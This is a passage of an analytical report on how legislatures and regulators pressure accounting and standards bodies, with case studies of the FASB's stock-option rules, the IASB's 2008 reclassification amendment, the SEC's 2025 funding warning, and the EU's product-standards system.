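Facilities that made commitments under an explicit threat of sanctions were less likely to keep them than facilities that made commitments without such a threat. Facilities with a poor compliance history were also less likely to follow through. Heavy surveillance by regulators made facilities more likely to keep their commitments, particularly when their competitors were also under surveillance.

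Short and Toffel explain the result by arguing that an explicit threat can undermine a company's sense that it ought to comply. A simpler explanation is that a company that promises something to escape a penalty has got what it wanted as soon as the threat of the penalty recedes. Regulators may also save explicit threats for the facilities they trust least, which would make threats look less effective than they are. Short and Toffel report a poor record as a separate factor, so it probably doesn't fully explain the result, but regulators may know things about a facility that don't appear in its record.

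This study examined threats to punish individual plants under an existing law. A standards body faces a threat of new rules, and its members' reasons for following the resulting standard have little to do with how the committee felt when it voted. The finding is still a good reason not to code a promise as a changed rule on the day the body makes it. It also suggests checking whether anyone kept watching after the threat was withdrawn.

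*Industry Self-regulation Under Government Intervention* (Mendoza, Dekker and Wielhouwer, 2020) compared different degrees of government involvement within one industry. It used 2010 data on all 8,655 Dutch firms that sold or advised on products such as mortgages and life insurance. A firm could join the industry's self-regulatory organisation, any of 16 trade associations, both, or neither. The self-regulatory organisation was a private foundation to which the Dutch financial markets regulator had delegated tasks. Unlike the trade associations, it had to report members who seriously broke the rules.

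Every firm had to fill in an annual questionnaire, and the regulator's software used the answers to work out which of 12 rules the firm was breaking. Firms averaged about one violation each. Mendoza and colleagues also counted voluntary steps that might help a firm comply, such as requesting an audit or attending a workshop.

Members of the self-regulatory organisation had about 10% fewer violations than non-members, after allowing for size, sales, products and voluntary steps. Trade association members had no such direct advantage, but they took 53% more voluntary steps, and each step was associated with about 5% fewer violations. Mendoza and colleagues conclude that self-regulation can be effective with or without much government involvement, and that it works through voluntary effort where the government is less involved.

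The evidence for the trade associations is rather thin. When the researchers matched firms that were alike in size, sales and products, association members took more voluntary steps than non-members but had about the same number of violations. In a similar comparison, members of the self-regulatory organisation had 0.18 fewer violations per firm than non-members, although they took slightly fewer voluntary steps.

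Membership may not be the cause even there. Members of the self-regulatory organisation got a discount on licence fees, and more than 90% of firms belonged, so the few that stayed out may have been unusual. Membership made no detectable difference among firms that started up in 2010, though these were only a small part of the sample. The organisation also administered the questionnaire for its own members, so it might have helped them give better answers without changing what they did. This is less likely because the questions didn't make it obvious which rules they were testing.

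None of these firms was threatened with new regulation if it didn't change, so the study can't show how often threats succeed. Its results fit Short and Toffel's finding on surveillance better than their finding on threats, because the organisation most clearly linked to fewer violations was the one that had to report its members to the regulator.

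## Congress and the American accounting board

The FASB proposed twice in about ten years that companies count the stock options they give employees as a cost, and members of Congress tried to stop it both times. The board backed down in 1994 but went ahead in 2004. The two disputes are unusually easy to compare because the board, the rule and many of the arguments were the same.

### What Congress could take away

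The SEC has the legal power to write accounting rules for listed companies, but has relied on the FASB to write them since 1973. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the SEC may recognise a private body's standards only if the body meets certain conditions. Among other things, most of its trustees must be independent of audit firms, and it must be able to deal promptly with new problems by majority vote. When the SEC confirmed in 2003 that the FASB met the conditions, it noted that it could still write rules itself or recognise a second body. It also said it would revise its decision if the FASB stopped meeting the SEC's expectations.

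The SEC had officially overruled the board only once, in the 1970s, over the costs of oil and gas exploration, according to a 2003 article in the finance magazine CFO. The SEC also has gentler ways to influence the board. It expects the board's parent foundation to consider the SEC's views on candidates before appointing anyone, and it refers accounting problems to the board and expects timely answers.

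Sarbanes-Oxley also replaced the board's voluntary contributions with an annual fee. The contributions had made up about a third of its budget and came from audit firms, their professional association and some 1,000 companies, any of which could stop paying if they disliked a rule. Dennis Beresford, who chaired the board during the first options dispute, told CFO that the change made it more independent of business but perhaps less independent of Washington, because the SEC could "give them a hard time with their budget". CFO Dive, a news site, reported that the 2026 fee was 11% below the previous year's $32.8 million, while the board budgeted $55.3 million for expenses, so the fee covers a little over half of its costs.

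Congress can put pressure on the board through the SEC. Members of Congress have proposed forbidding the SEC to recognise a particular standard, ordering it to take over more of the standard-setting, and stopping it from approving the fee.

### How an option becomes a cost

A stock option gives an employee the right to buy shares later at a price fixed today. Suppose a company's shares trade at $20, and it grants 100,000 options to buy at $20 to employees who must stay four years to earn them. Under a 1972 rule, the company's cost was the share price on the day of the grant minus the option's price. That difference is zero here, so the company would have reported no cost, even though an employee would presumably pay something for the right to buy at $20 for years to come.

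The FASB wanted companies to estimate the options' value on the day of the grant and spread that cost over the years in which employees earned them. FW Cook's *Summary of 1995 Legislative and Related Developments Affecting Executive Compensation* (1996) explains that companies make the estimate with an option-pricing model such as Black-Scholes. If the options last five years, the interest rate is 4%, the shares pay no dividend and their volatility is 40% a year, Black-Scholes values each option at about $8.24. The grant then costs $824,000, or $206,000 a year for four years. A company that would otherwise report a pre-tax profit of $1 million a year reports $794,000.

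Opponents of counting employee stock options as an expense argued that the company paid out no cash, that earnings per share already reflected the extra shares, and that nobody could measure the options' value reliably. But the SEC Historical Society's *"Worthless" Stock Options* points out that companies already valued shares they issued for other services. Leaving options out of expenses was therefore an odd exception, and it made companies that paid in options hard to compare with those that paid in cash.

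### The retreat of 1994

Congress first pushed the FASB towards making companies count stock options as an expense. The board had set its options project aside in 1988. In 1991 Senator Carl Levin introduced a bill that would have required companies to expense options, and the board resumed work the next year, partly because of the bill, according to CFO magazine.

In June 1993 the board published its proposal. Companies would disclose the cost of stock options in the notes to their accounts for three years, then deduct it from profit. Senator Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill, S. 1175, telling the SEC to block the change. In a memo on the bill, *S.1175 to overturn FASB's stock option ruling*, McCormick (1993) quotes Lieberman as saying that the board's approach "may be defensible" as abstract accounting theory but was unnecessary and disruptive from the standpoint of jobs and competitiveness.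 In a letter to Levin, Beresford (1994) replied that the board had neither the mandate nor the competence to judge a rule's economic consequences, and that accounts which favoured one industry would withhold information from investors.

Few influential people agreed with the board. In a statement that November, Lieberman (1993) listed opponents including three of the four SEC commissioners, the Council of Institutional Investors and the six largest audit firms. Silicon Valley employees held a protest rally in March 1994.

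The Senate voted on the dispute on 3 May 1994, though accounts disagree about whether it ever did. The votes were on nonbinding amendments, not on Lieberman's bill. The Congressional Record's index entry for the *Consumer Reporting Reform Act* lists two debates about the board that day, during work on an unrelated bill about consumer credit reports. Lieberman's amendment, which urged the board to keep the existing treatment of options, passed by 88 to 9 (ProPublica, *Senate Vote 98*). Levin's amendment, which defended the board's independence and said that Congress shouldn't legislate accounting rules, passed by 94 to 2 (ProPublica, *Senate Vote 97*).

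At least 82 senators must have voted for both amendments, one urging the board to drop its proposal and the other opposing the kind of law that would have forced it to. The second vote makes it less certain that Congress would have acted, even though the 88–9 vote for the first was well above the two-thirds needed to override a president's veto.

The board resisted at first. In June, Beresford (1994) replied to Lieberman and Senator Barbara Boxer, who were unhappy about delay, that deliberations had begun on 8 June and that the board couldn't skip its normal procedures just because the proposal was unpopular. But by the end of the year, the board had decided to require only disclosure. The company in the example could go on reporting a profit of $1 million, as long as a note said that it would have been $794,000 with the options deducted. The final standard, published in October 1995, encouraged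 companies to deduct the cost voluntarily, and a few did.

Beresford told CFO that the resolution was "basically a warning shot" and that the bigger worry was a Lieberman bill that would have made the SEC redo the whole standard-setting process, effectively putting the board out of business. CFO dates this bill to 1993, but the description better fits one that Lieberman introduced in October 1994, about two months before the board retreated. That bill would have required the SEC to vote on every new FASB standard.

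SEC chairman Arthur Levitt's advice probably mattered at least as much. In letters to senators, Levitt had praised the existing process and said that standard-setters shouldn't judge economic or social policy. But he also advised the board not to risk its future by requiring companies to expense options, and later called that advice "the biggest mistake I made" as chairman. The board derives its authority from the SEC, so it could hardly expect to survive a fight with Congress if the SEC's chairman thought it would lose.

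The threat from Congress probably contributed to the board's retreat, but it is hard to say how much. The board's opponents included its main professional audience as well as politicians, and James Leisenring, one of the two members who voted against the retreat, recalled that the board had "no support from anyone". With so little support, it might eventually have softened its rule even if no senator had taken an interest. But Levitt was worried about the board's future, and audit firms and companies couldn't have shut it down on their own.

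The final standard was a defeat for the board because it fell short of the 1993 proposal, and this counts as a success for Congress only on that comparison. The standard still looks like a modest reform of the 1972 rule, because it added a disclosure.

### The rule of 2004

In 2003 all seven board members voted for expensing options. Representatives David Dreier and Anna Eshoo had already introduced a bill to stop the SEC recognising any new rule on options for three years while it studied their economic effects. A later bill, H.R. 3574, got further, passing the House of Representatives by 312 to 111 on 20 July 2004 with majorities of both parties in favour, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 397*.

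H.R. 3574, the Stock Option Accounting Reform Act, was presented as a compromise. NCEO, an organisation that studies employee ownership, explains its provisions in *House Votes to Block Options Expensing; FASB Says Delay Possible* (2004). Companies would have to expense only the options of their five best-paid executives, and no rule could take effect until the government had spent a year studying the consequences. When valuing options, companies would also have to assume that their share price never fluctuated. This would make options look much cheaper, because an employee gains from a rise in the share price but can ignore a fall.

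With zero volatility, each option in the example is worth $3.63 instead of $8.24. NCEO says the top five executives usually held less than 20% of the options at large companies. If they held 20%, the annual cost would fall from $206,000 to about $18,000, and the company would report a profit of about $982,000. The company would have to correct the estimate when the executives exercised their options, but the bill would still have removed most of the cost from the accounts.

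Supporters of the bill had a reasonable argument about who should decide. In the House debate, printed in the Congressional Record as *Stock Option Accounting Reform Act* (2004), Representative Michael Oxley said that Congress was ultimately responsible for the economy and should stop the board in extraordinary circumstances. Eshoo argued that companies would drop option plans for ordinary staff while executives negotiated other rewards. She also pointed out that Congress had just overhauled corporate oversight with Sarbanes-Oxley, so members could hardly claim that Congress must leave expert bodies alone. These arguments are about the effects of a rule and don't show that options cost nothing. Representative Zoe Lofgren came closer to an accounting objection, complaining that the board's method could put a value on an option to buy at $40 when the shares traded at $18. Such an option may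 well be worth something if it has years left to run, though its value is hard to estimate.

The Senate received the bill the next day and referred it to its Banking Committee on 7 September. The committee's chairman, Richard Shelby, and its senior Democrat had said they wouldn't hold hearings. Treasury & Risk's *Can Congress Derail Options Expensing* (2004) reported that observers didn't expect the Senate to take up the bill. It didn't, and the board issued its rule in December.

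Companies did get some extra time. Before the final rule appeared, the SEC's chief accountant said a one-year delay would be sensible, and a FASB member said the board would consider requests for one. The board moved the starting date from the end of 2004 to the middle of 2005, and the SEC then let most companies wait until their next financial year. Opponents in the House had wanted a delay mainly to prevent the rule.

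### What had changed in ten years

| | 1993–94 | 2003–04 |
|---|---|---|
| Furthest step in Congress | Senate passes a nonbinding amendment, 88–9 | House passes a bill, 312–111 |
| SEC chairman | Advises the board to retreat | Supports the board |
| Senate Banking Committee | No chairman publicly blocking the bills | Chairman refuses to hold hearings |
| Largest audit firms | Oppose expensing | Support expensing |
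| International board | No similar rule | Requires expensing |
| Recent events | High-technology firms growing quickly | Enron and other accounting scandals |

The chance of a law if the board refused (p0 in the earlier inequality) was low in 2004. The House passed a bill with 312 votes, which went further than the Senate's expression of opinion in 1994. But the bill also had to pass the Senate, where Shelby could hold it in committee. Representative Paul Kanjorski, who led the opposition in the House debate, said openly that the bill seemed unlikely to become law.

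Enron's collapse can't explain the difference by itself, because the House voted for the bill two and a half years later. Its influence was probably indirect. The scandals made senators and regulators warier of anything that looked like helping companies hide costs, and gave companies a reason to show investors that their accounts were honest. Kanjorski said that nearly 600 companies had adopted expensing or were about to, and their decisions weakened the claim that the rule would be ruinous.

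The SEC's change of position mattered because the bill would have restricted what the SEC could recognise. In 1994 the board had faced Congress without the SEC's support. In 2003 SEC chairman William Donaldson said that "we have crossed the Rubicon", and the SEC Historical Society describes the Commission's support this time as unwavering. The international board's rule, issued in February 2004, made it harder for the American board to retreat, since American accounts would have fallen behind those of countries that adopted the rule. But the rule could not stop Congress from passing a law, so it seems less important than Shelby or the SEC.

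Comparing two disputes can't fully separate these causes, because almost everything changed in the board's favour at once. Shelby's refusal is the most convincing single explanation for the bill's failure. A different chairman might have held hearings, and a board facing a Senate vote might have offered more than a delay. The SEC's support may better explain why the board took the risk, because the board voted for expensing in 2003, when nobody could be sure what the Senate would do.

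The retreat may have done harm in the meantime. Kanjorski cited a study in which economists at Texas A&M University found that companies whose chief executives held options worth 52 times their salary were 70% more likely to have to correct their accounts than similar companies whose chief executives had few options. This doesn't show that expensing options would have prevented the errors, since companies that pay so heavily in options may differ in other ways.

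Between the two disputes, Congress also pressed the board over derivatives and company mergers. The merger project abolished pooling, a method that let companies combine their books without recording the full price of the acquisition. Cisco's controller told a Senate hearing that abolishing it would stifle technology and slow job creation, and members of Congress introduced legislation. The board still issued far-reaching rules on both subjects. People mention these cases much less often than the 1994 retreat, and leaving them out would make Congress look more successful than it was.

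### Three weeks in 2009

Kanjorski later pressured the board too. In early 2009 banks held large amounts of mortgage securities that hardly anyone would buy, and accounting rules made them report many of these at very low market prices. Bankers said this exaggerated their losses and worsened the financial crisis. On 12 March a House subcommittee that Kanjorski chaired questioned FASB chairman Robert Herz. Kanjorski warned that Congress would act if the standard-setters didn't, and members pressed Herz to produce new guidance within three weeks. A bill already before the House, H.R. 1349, would have moved oversight of accounting rules from the SEC to a new federal board that included bank regulators.

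The FASB published proposals within days, gave the public about two weeks to comment and voted on 2 April, three weeks after the hearing. The options standard had taken more than two years from proposal to publication.

One change gave companies more room to disregard prices from forced sales when they valued a security in an inactive market. Another changed how they reported losses on securities whose fall in value wasn't temporary. Suppose a bank paid $100 for a mortgage bond, now expects to lose $5 of the payments, and could sell the bond for only $60. Under the old rule, the bank had to deduct the full $40 from profit once it judged that the fall wasn't temporary. Under the new rule, it deducted $5 and reported the other $35 outside profit, provided that it didn't intend to sell the bond and probably wouldn't have to. The bond still appeared on the balance sheet at $60.

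Some banks benefited immediately, because the board let them apply the changes to the first quarter of 2009. Wells Fargo reported that the valuation guidance increased the value of its securities by about $4.5 billion before tax, nearly all of which was recorded outside profit. Citigroup said that the new treatment of losses added roughly $0.6 billion to its pre-tax income, in a quarter when its net profit was $1.6 billion. These figures come from two very large banks and aren't evidence that the changes made the banking system safer, since the mortgages behind the bonds were as likely to default as before.

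The board also had good technical reasons to act. A bank that intends to hold a bond until it is repaid will lose only what the borrowers fail to pay, so it helps investors to see that loss separately from a fall in price caused by a temporary lack of buyers. In a December 2008 study ordered by Congress, the SEC advised against suspending fair-value accounting but recommended better guidance on inactive markets and a review of how companies report lasting losses. The board had already begun work on valuation guidance in February and planned to finish by the middle of the year, so pressure from Congress may have brought that guidance forward by only a few months.

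The haste still had drawbacks. Two of the five board members voted against the change to how banks report losses, and investors had very little time to object. Their comments did lead the board to drop the draft's presumption that sales in some inactive markets were distressed unless companies had evidence otherwise. The board also kept fair-value accounting, which some bankers and politicians had wanted it to suspend. Congress quickly won a substantial concession, but earlier work by regulators and the board had done much to set the direction of the change.

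The threat was much more believable than in 2004. Members of both parties wanted action during an emergency, and no committee chairman like Shelby opposed it. Conceding was also easier for the board because it could defend much of the change on accounting grounds, whereas in 2004 it would have had to abandon a rule that every board member had supported.

### The threat to the fee

In 2023 the FASB required companies to give investors more detail about the income taxes they pay to different governments. In July 2025 Republicans on the House Appropriations Committee proposed a spending bill that would have barred the SEC from approving the board's annual budget unless it withdrew the requirement, according to Bloomberg Government's *GOP Targets Accounting Board Funds Over Tax Disclosure Rules* (2025). A commentator quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Accountants' New Warning* called this use of a spending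 bill against the FASB unprecedented.

The 2025 proposal didn't need its own hearing in the Senate Banking Committee, the obstacle that had stopped the 2004 bill, because it was attached to a spending bill. Congress has to pass some spending law to keep the government running. NCEO had suggested in 2004 that the options bill could pass only if it was attached to other legislation. The 2025 provision also gave the board a clear incentive to withdraw the rule, since the SEC could approve the board's budget again as soon as it did.

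The spending law that President Trump signed in early February 2026 left out the provision, CFO Dive reported, and the board kept its rule. In March 2026 the SEC approved that year's fee. The House committee's spending bill for fiscal year 2027 doesn't repeat the threat, according to Thomson Reuters' *House GOP Calls for IRS, SEC Funding Cuts*. The case is still pending under a five-year limit, but so far the threat appears to have lapsed. Negotiators often drop provisions like this from a final spending law, and the board may have counted on that.

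The SEC itself has been steering the board more gently. In May 2026 it proposed letting public companies report twice a year instead of every quarter, and chairman Paul Atkins asked the FASB to consider whether its own rules forced companies to include unimportant information in those reports. Unlike the SEC's 2025 warning to the international board, his request came with no stated consequence for refusing, so it was not a threat in the narrow sense. FASB chair Richard Jones told Bloomberg Government, in *SEC Draws Accounting Board Into Semiannual Reporting Plan* (2026), that it was fair to ask whether the requirements should change, but that the existing standards worked for both timetables. In June, Jones refused to postpone a separate rule that makes companies break down their main expenses, although executives had asked for more time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accounting Leader Reiterates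 Corporate Expense Rules Deadline* (2026).

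## The European Union, the SEC and the international accounting board

In October 2008 the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) changed a rule six days after European finance ministers demanded it. Eight months later the ministers pressed the board again, but it kept to its own plan.

### What the board needs from others

More than 140 jurisdictions have chosen to use the IASB's standards. In the EU, the Commission decides whether to endorse each new or amended standard, after taking advice from a body called EFRAG and putting the question to a committee of member states. The EU can also adopt a standard without some of its paragraphs (a "carve-out"). It had done this with IAS 39, the standard on financial instruments, before the 2008 dispute over that standard.

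Carve-outs give the EU an easy fallback to the board's own rule, because it can keep most of a standard and leave out the part it dislikes. The FASB's opponents in Congress, by contrast, needed a new law. Carve-outs work best against a prohibition, since deleting a paragraph can remove a ban but can't supply a new method of measuring losses.

A carve-out can also be costly for European companies listed in New York. Since 2007 the SEC has accepted foreign companies' accounts under the international standards without requiring a reconciliation, a statement of how the figures would differ under American rules. The exemption covers accounts that follow the standards as the IASB issues them, so a company that relied on a European carve-out might not qualify.

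The board also needs money, and its parent, the IFRS Foundation, depends largely on voluntary contributions from governments and companies. The European Commission's report on the *activities of the IFRS Foundation, EFRAG and PIOB in 2024* (2025) puts the Commission's own grant at €3.05 million, or 17% of contributions for the accounting board, which implies a total of about €18 million. No other contributor gave more. The EU and its member states together provided 32.8%, Asia and Oceania 34.8%, the large accounting networks 14.7% and the Americas 5.5%. The IFRS Foundation (2025) said in late 2025 that just over a quarter of the jurisdictions that require its accounting standards contributed anything. This isn't very surprising, since a country can use the standards without paying for them.

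Losing the EU's endorsement would probably hurt the board more than losing its grant. Liikanen (2026), chair of the foundation's trustees, told the European Parliament that the EU's decision to adopt the standards more than 20 years ago had encouraged the rest of the world to follow.

### Nine days in October 2008

IAS 39 required banks to value assets held for trading at market prices and to deduct any fall from profit. American rules allowed banks to move assets out of the trading category in rare circumstances, but the international rules didn't. When markets collapsed in the autumn of 2008, European governments complained that the difference put their banks at a disadvantage.

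On 7 October the EU's finance ministers, meeting as the Ecofin Council, called for a quick solution. A Commission press release, reproduced in Mondo Visione's *Accounting Standards* (2008), quotes their conclusions. They urged the IASB and the FASB to work together and expected a solution by the end of the month that banks could apply to their third-quarter accounts. They also welcomed the Commission's readiness "to bring forward appropriate measures". The ministers didn't mention a carve-out, but The Accountant, a trade magazine, reported that the IASB was under pressure because the EU might otherwise act alone, possibly with further carve-outs. This counts as a threat even under the narrower definition, because the ministers implied a consequence. Leaders of the euro-area countries repeated the demand on 12 October.

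The board normally gave the public at least three months to comment on a proposal, but this time the foundation's trustees agreed that it could skip the usual steps. IAS Plus' *Reclassification of Financial Instruments Under IAS 39*, a set of notes on the board's meeting, records that the chairman called the immediate issue political. Members voted 11–2 to publish without consultation, and one objected strongly to both the content and the procedure. The board adopted the amendment on 13 October.

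EFRAG advised in favour of the change the next day. On 15 October the member states' committee voted for it unanimously, and the Commission adopted it.

The board had backdated the amendment to 1 July, also by a vote of 11–2. A bank deciding in late October already knew which of its assets had lost the most value since the summer, so it could choose those. One member wanted companies to disclose enough for readers to spot the use of hindsight, but the staff thought the draft already covered this.

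The board also dropped a paragraph on impairment, meaning losses that a company expects to last. American banks rarely reclassified assets because American impairment rules discouraged it. The staff had drafted guidance based on those rules, but the two systems were too different to reconcile quickly. European banks could therefore reclassify assets as American banks could, but without the rules that discouraged it, which weakens the argument that the amendment gave both sides the same rules.

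Political pressure almost certainly caused the change. David Tweedie, the IASB's chairman, told The Accountant that the board would not have made it "had it not been for the crisis" and would have preferred the Americans to change their rules. The crisis alone might eventually have led the board to reconsider IAS 39, but it wouldn't explain why the board skipped consultation or why the amendment took effect in the quarter the ministers had specified.

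### What reclassification did to a bank's accounts

A hypothetical bank has assets of €1,000 million and equity of €30 million, which is what remains for the owners after subtracting debts. On 1 July it holds €39 million of bonds for trading. By the end of December the bonds would sell for only €33 million, and the bank has earned €4 million from its other business. The table ignores tax and interest on the bonds.

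| | Bonds stay in the trading category | Bonds reclassified from 1 July |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the bonds in the accounts | €33 million | €39 million |
| Result for the half-year | Loss of €2 million | Profit of €4 million |
| Equity at the end of the year | €28 million | €34 million |

After reclassification, the bank ignores the fall in price unless it expects borrowers to miss payments. If it keeps the bonds and the borrowers repay in full, the €6 million loss will prove temporary, and the right-hand column will look more sensible. If it runs short of cash and has to sell, it will have kept a real loss out of its main accounts. The amendment required extra disclosure, so a careful reader could work out what the result would have been without reclassification.

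The bonds in the example are about 4% of the bank's assets but are worth more than its equity. Real banks had similar proportions. Of 219 European banks that followed the international standards, about a third used the amendment extensively in their 2008 accounts. On average, they reclassified assets worth 3.9% of total assets and 131% of equity. This raised their average return on equity from −1.4% to 1.3% and increased their regulatory capital, the cushion that supervisors require against losses. At Pohjola Bank in Finland, the return on equity rose from −4.55% to 4.76%.

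European securities regulators surveyed only 100 financial companies, not all of them banks, and found that 61% had used the option. The banks that reclassified seem to have been in more trouble than the others. Only 4 of the 143 banks that didn't reclassify received direct government support, a smaller share than among the banks that did reclassify. The amendment changed what banks reported, as the ministers had wanted, but it may have made some weak banks look healthier than they were.

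### The demands that followed

The Commission soon asked for more. According to IAS Plus' *EC asks IASB to amend IAS 39* (2008), it wrote to the board in late October with three requests, all to be settled in time for the 2008 year-end accounts:

- Companies should be able to reclassify assets that they had themselves chosen to value at market prices.
- The board should clarify whether synthetic collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of credit risk built from derivatives, contained a derivative that companies had to value separately at market prices.
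- When a bond that a bank might sell fell in value for lasting reasons, part of the fall should stay out of profit.

The board had already rejected the first idea at its October meeting. It had also issued a joint statement with the FASB saying that the two would act together in future, which The Accountant interpreted as a refusal to be played off against each other. The FASB nevertheless changed its own rules in April 2009, under pressure from Congress, and Europeans began calling on the IASB to do the same.

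In June the finance ministers summoned Tweedie to Luxembourg to explain what the board was doing. The Accountant reported at the time that accountants feared the board would lose its credibility as an independent standard-setter if it gave in, and that Europe might write its own version of the rules if it refused.

Tweedie refused to copy the American changes and offered the ministers a timetable. The board, which had decided several weeks earlier to speed up its full review of IAS 39, would publish a draft on classification and measurement in July and finish the standard in time for companies' 2009 accounts. The French and German finance ministers, two of the board's fiercest critics, reportedly accepted the plan. The board issued the new standard, IFRS 9, in November 2009. Companies didn't have to use it until 2013 but could adopt it earlier. European companies had to wait for the EU to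 endorse it first.

European pressure probably helped the ministers get the faster timetable, but G20 leaders had also asked for improvements by the end of 2009. The board kept control of the content and consulted the public, neither of which it had done in October.

### Why the ministers got less the second time

In October the ministers wanted one permission that already existed in American rules, and the board could grant it with a short amendment. The new demand, to copy the American impairment rules, would have been much harder to meet. Tweedie argued that those rules differed so much from the international ones that adopting part of them wouldn't put banks on an equal footing. He also pointed out that American bankers were already complaining that European banks had the advantage.

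A carve-out would also have been less useful to the EU than in October, when the EU could in principle have removed the ban on reclassification by leaving it out of the European version of IAS 39. Changing how banks measured lasting losses would probably have required new text, which the EU would have had to find people to draft and then defend to investors.

The ministers also had more time in June than in October, when the third quarter had just ended and banks were about to report their results. In June the next full-year accounts were still months away, and the board was promising a new standard in time for them. A second emergency amendment would probably have harmed the board more than the first, because it would have confirmed that any large jurisdiction could get a new rule by threatening to leave.

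It is hard to say how much each of these differences mattered, but the board's timetable seems the most important, because it let the ministers drop the threat without appearing to have lost. A timetable probably wouldn't have worked in October, when they wanted relief within weeks.

### The SEC's warning of 2025

American companies don't use the international standards, so the SEC can't remove paragraphs from them. Its power over the board comes from the 2007 exemption for foreign companies. In the remarks published by CLS Blue Sky Blog, the SEC's chief accountant estimated that foreign companies listed in the United States were worth more than $14 trillion in December 2025. Those using the international standards made up about 75% of this, or roughly $10.5 trillion.

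On 10 September 2025, SEC chairman Paul Atkins, who had voted for the exemption as a commissioner in 2007, warned at an event in Paris that the SEC might reconsider it. The SEC had granted the exemption partly because it expected the IASB to have stable funding. Atkins said that if the IASB lacked "full, stable funding", the SEC "may need to engage in a retrospective review of that decision". The law firm Cooley reproduces the passage in its post *SEC Chair Atkins Urges IFRS Foundation to Forego ISSB Support*. Atkins also told the IFRS Foundation to put accounting ahead of "specious and speculative issues". He was referring to the work of the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), which the foundation set up in 2021 to write rules on what companies disclose about climate change and similar matters.

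The same day, the foundation replied that it funded the two boards separately and that neither board's standards imposed requirements on the other, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chair Threatens Global Companies’ Accounting Flexibility* (2025). In December the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, complained that most of the foundation's money went to the sustainability board. Both statements may be true. If the budgets are separate, closing the sustainability board wouldn't automatically give the accounting board more money, but the same trustees have to raise funds for both.

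This threat is weaker than the EU's in 2008. The SEC could probably end the exemption without Congress, since it created the exemption by changing its own rules, but Atkins only raised the possibility of a review. The foundation also can't comply just by voting, because it needs money from governments and companies. If the SEC carried out the threat, the standards would become less useful to companies that want American investors, which would give governments less reason to fund the board.

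Ending the exemption would also conflict with other SEC goals. Accounting Today's *SEC aims to renew global coordination of accounting, auditing standards* reports that Hohl hoped to bring American and international rules closer together to save companies money. Another SEC official warned at the same conference that failing to solve the funding problem risked fragmentation and higher costs. Making foreign companies reconcile their accounts again would impose some of those costs.

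It also isn't clear what would satisfy the SEC. Dan Goelzer, a former SEC general counsel, told Treasury Today that the speech was "a shot across the bow" and that the SEC's leaders were plainly unsympathetic to sustainability and climate disclosure. If that is their main objection, funding the accounting board well might not end the threat. The foundation can't easily drop its sustainability work, because more than 45 jurisdictions now use the newer board's standards. This fits Héritier and Lehmkuhl's hypothesis about rule-makers that answer to several authorities.

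In June 2025, the SEC separately asked for comments on which foreign companies should get lighter treatment. By mid-2026 it hadn't proposed any formal rule changes as a result, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke.

### What the IFRS Foundation was already doing

The foundation has made many changes since the warning, but most of them were under way before it.

| Change | Before 10 September 2025 | Since then |
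|---|---|---|
| Lower costs | Review begins in 2024; job cuts announced in April 2025 | Small surplus for 2025 |
| Smaller boards | Trustees decide in June 2025 to go from 14 members to 10 | Draft constitution in August 2026 |
| More money from governments | Trustees discuss it in March 2025 | Appeal to the European Parliament in March 2026 |
| Long-term funding plan | Five-year projections in June 2025 | Trustees approve a plan, announced in August 2026 |

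The foundation's financial problems are enough to explain the cuts. In April 2025 the IFRS Foundation (2025) reported a pre-tax deficit of £1.6 million for the previous year and announced cuts of about 15% in staff costs. Without these cuts, it expected the deficit to grow, because some of the sustainability board's start-up funding would end in 2026. The legal information service i-law put the average pay of ordinary board members at £518,000, so having eight fewer board members would save about £4.1 million a year.

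Atkins might have complained in private before the speech, but he became SEC chairman only in April 2025, months after the review began. The IFRS Foundation's *Meeting summary* (2025) for March shows that the trustees had already discussed preliminary changes to the constitution and the risk of losing government funding.

The trustees took the warning seriously enough to discuss the SEC's feedback at their October 2025 meeting. The warning may also have helped them ask for money. In March 2026 Liikanen told the European Parliament that EU funding had not kept pace with inflation, and mentioned American acceptance of the standards among the benefits for European companies. The SEC was threatening that benefit. However, the trustees had been trying to get more money from governments for at least a year, so Liikanen might well have made the same appeal without the warning.

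The accounting board also has a new chair, Sam Woods. Lugo (2026), in *Outlook 2026*, reported that the foundation had not renewed the previous chair's term, which ended in June 2026, and had refused to say why. There is no good reason to credit the change of chair to the SEC.

In August the IFRS Foundation (2026) announced a five-year plan that is hard to read as a concession. Nearly a year after Atkins demanded stable funding for accounting, the foundation was still putting it in place. The accounting board may draw on its reserves for now, while the foundation seeks contributions from financial-market participants and more income from licensing. The sustainability board has already secured funding that, with its existing income, should support it through 2031, and it will get a new seat in Geneva.

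The draft constitution would make it easier for a smaller accounting board to pass standards. Under the present rules, a ten-member board would need eight votes, so three members could block a standard. The IFRS Foundation (2026) proposes a simple majority plus one, or seven votes out of ten. It also proposes cutting the seats normally reserved for each of three regions (Europe, the Americas, and Asia and Oceania) from four to two. The trustees asked for comments by 16 November 2026 and said they would decide on the final text after considering them. Even if they adopt the draft unchanged, that shouldn't count as a success for the SEC, because they had decided to shrink the boards three months before the warning. The case remains pending until September 2030 under a five-year limit.

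## The European Commission and the product standards bodies

The European Commission has more power over European product standards than it has over international accounting rules. It orders the standards, helps fund the organisations that write them and decides whether the finished texts have legal effect. These powers make it easy to reject a bad standard, but they were much less useful in 2025, when the standards for the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) were late and the Commission needed them finished.

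### From a request to the Official Journal

Since 1985, EU product laws have mostly set essential requirements and left the technical details to standards. A law on ladders might require them to stay upright in normal use without specifying an angle or load. The Commission would then ask CEN for a standard with a suitable tipping test, and CEN could accept or refuse.

If CEN accepts, a technical committee of experts drafts the standard. Commission officials can attend as observers and explain the law, but they don't vote or write the text. National standards bodies and other interested groups comment on the draft in a public Enquiry. The national bodies then normally hold a Formal Vote on the final version.

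CEN next offers the standard to the Commission, which checks it against the law and the original request. The Commission described this step in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Assessors use a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC to check, for instance, whether the text leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether the tests are reproducible. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, and ladders that meet the standard are then presumed to comply with the law. Member states and the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference.

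A manufacturer doesn't have to use the standard, because Regulation 1025/2012, which governs the system, defines standards as voluntary (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2024). But a manufacturer that ignores the standard has to show in some other way that its ladder is safe, which will often be slower and less certain, so companies want standards that the Commission has cited.

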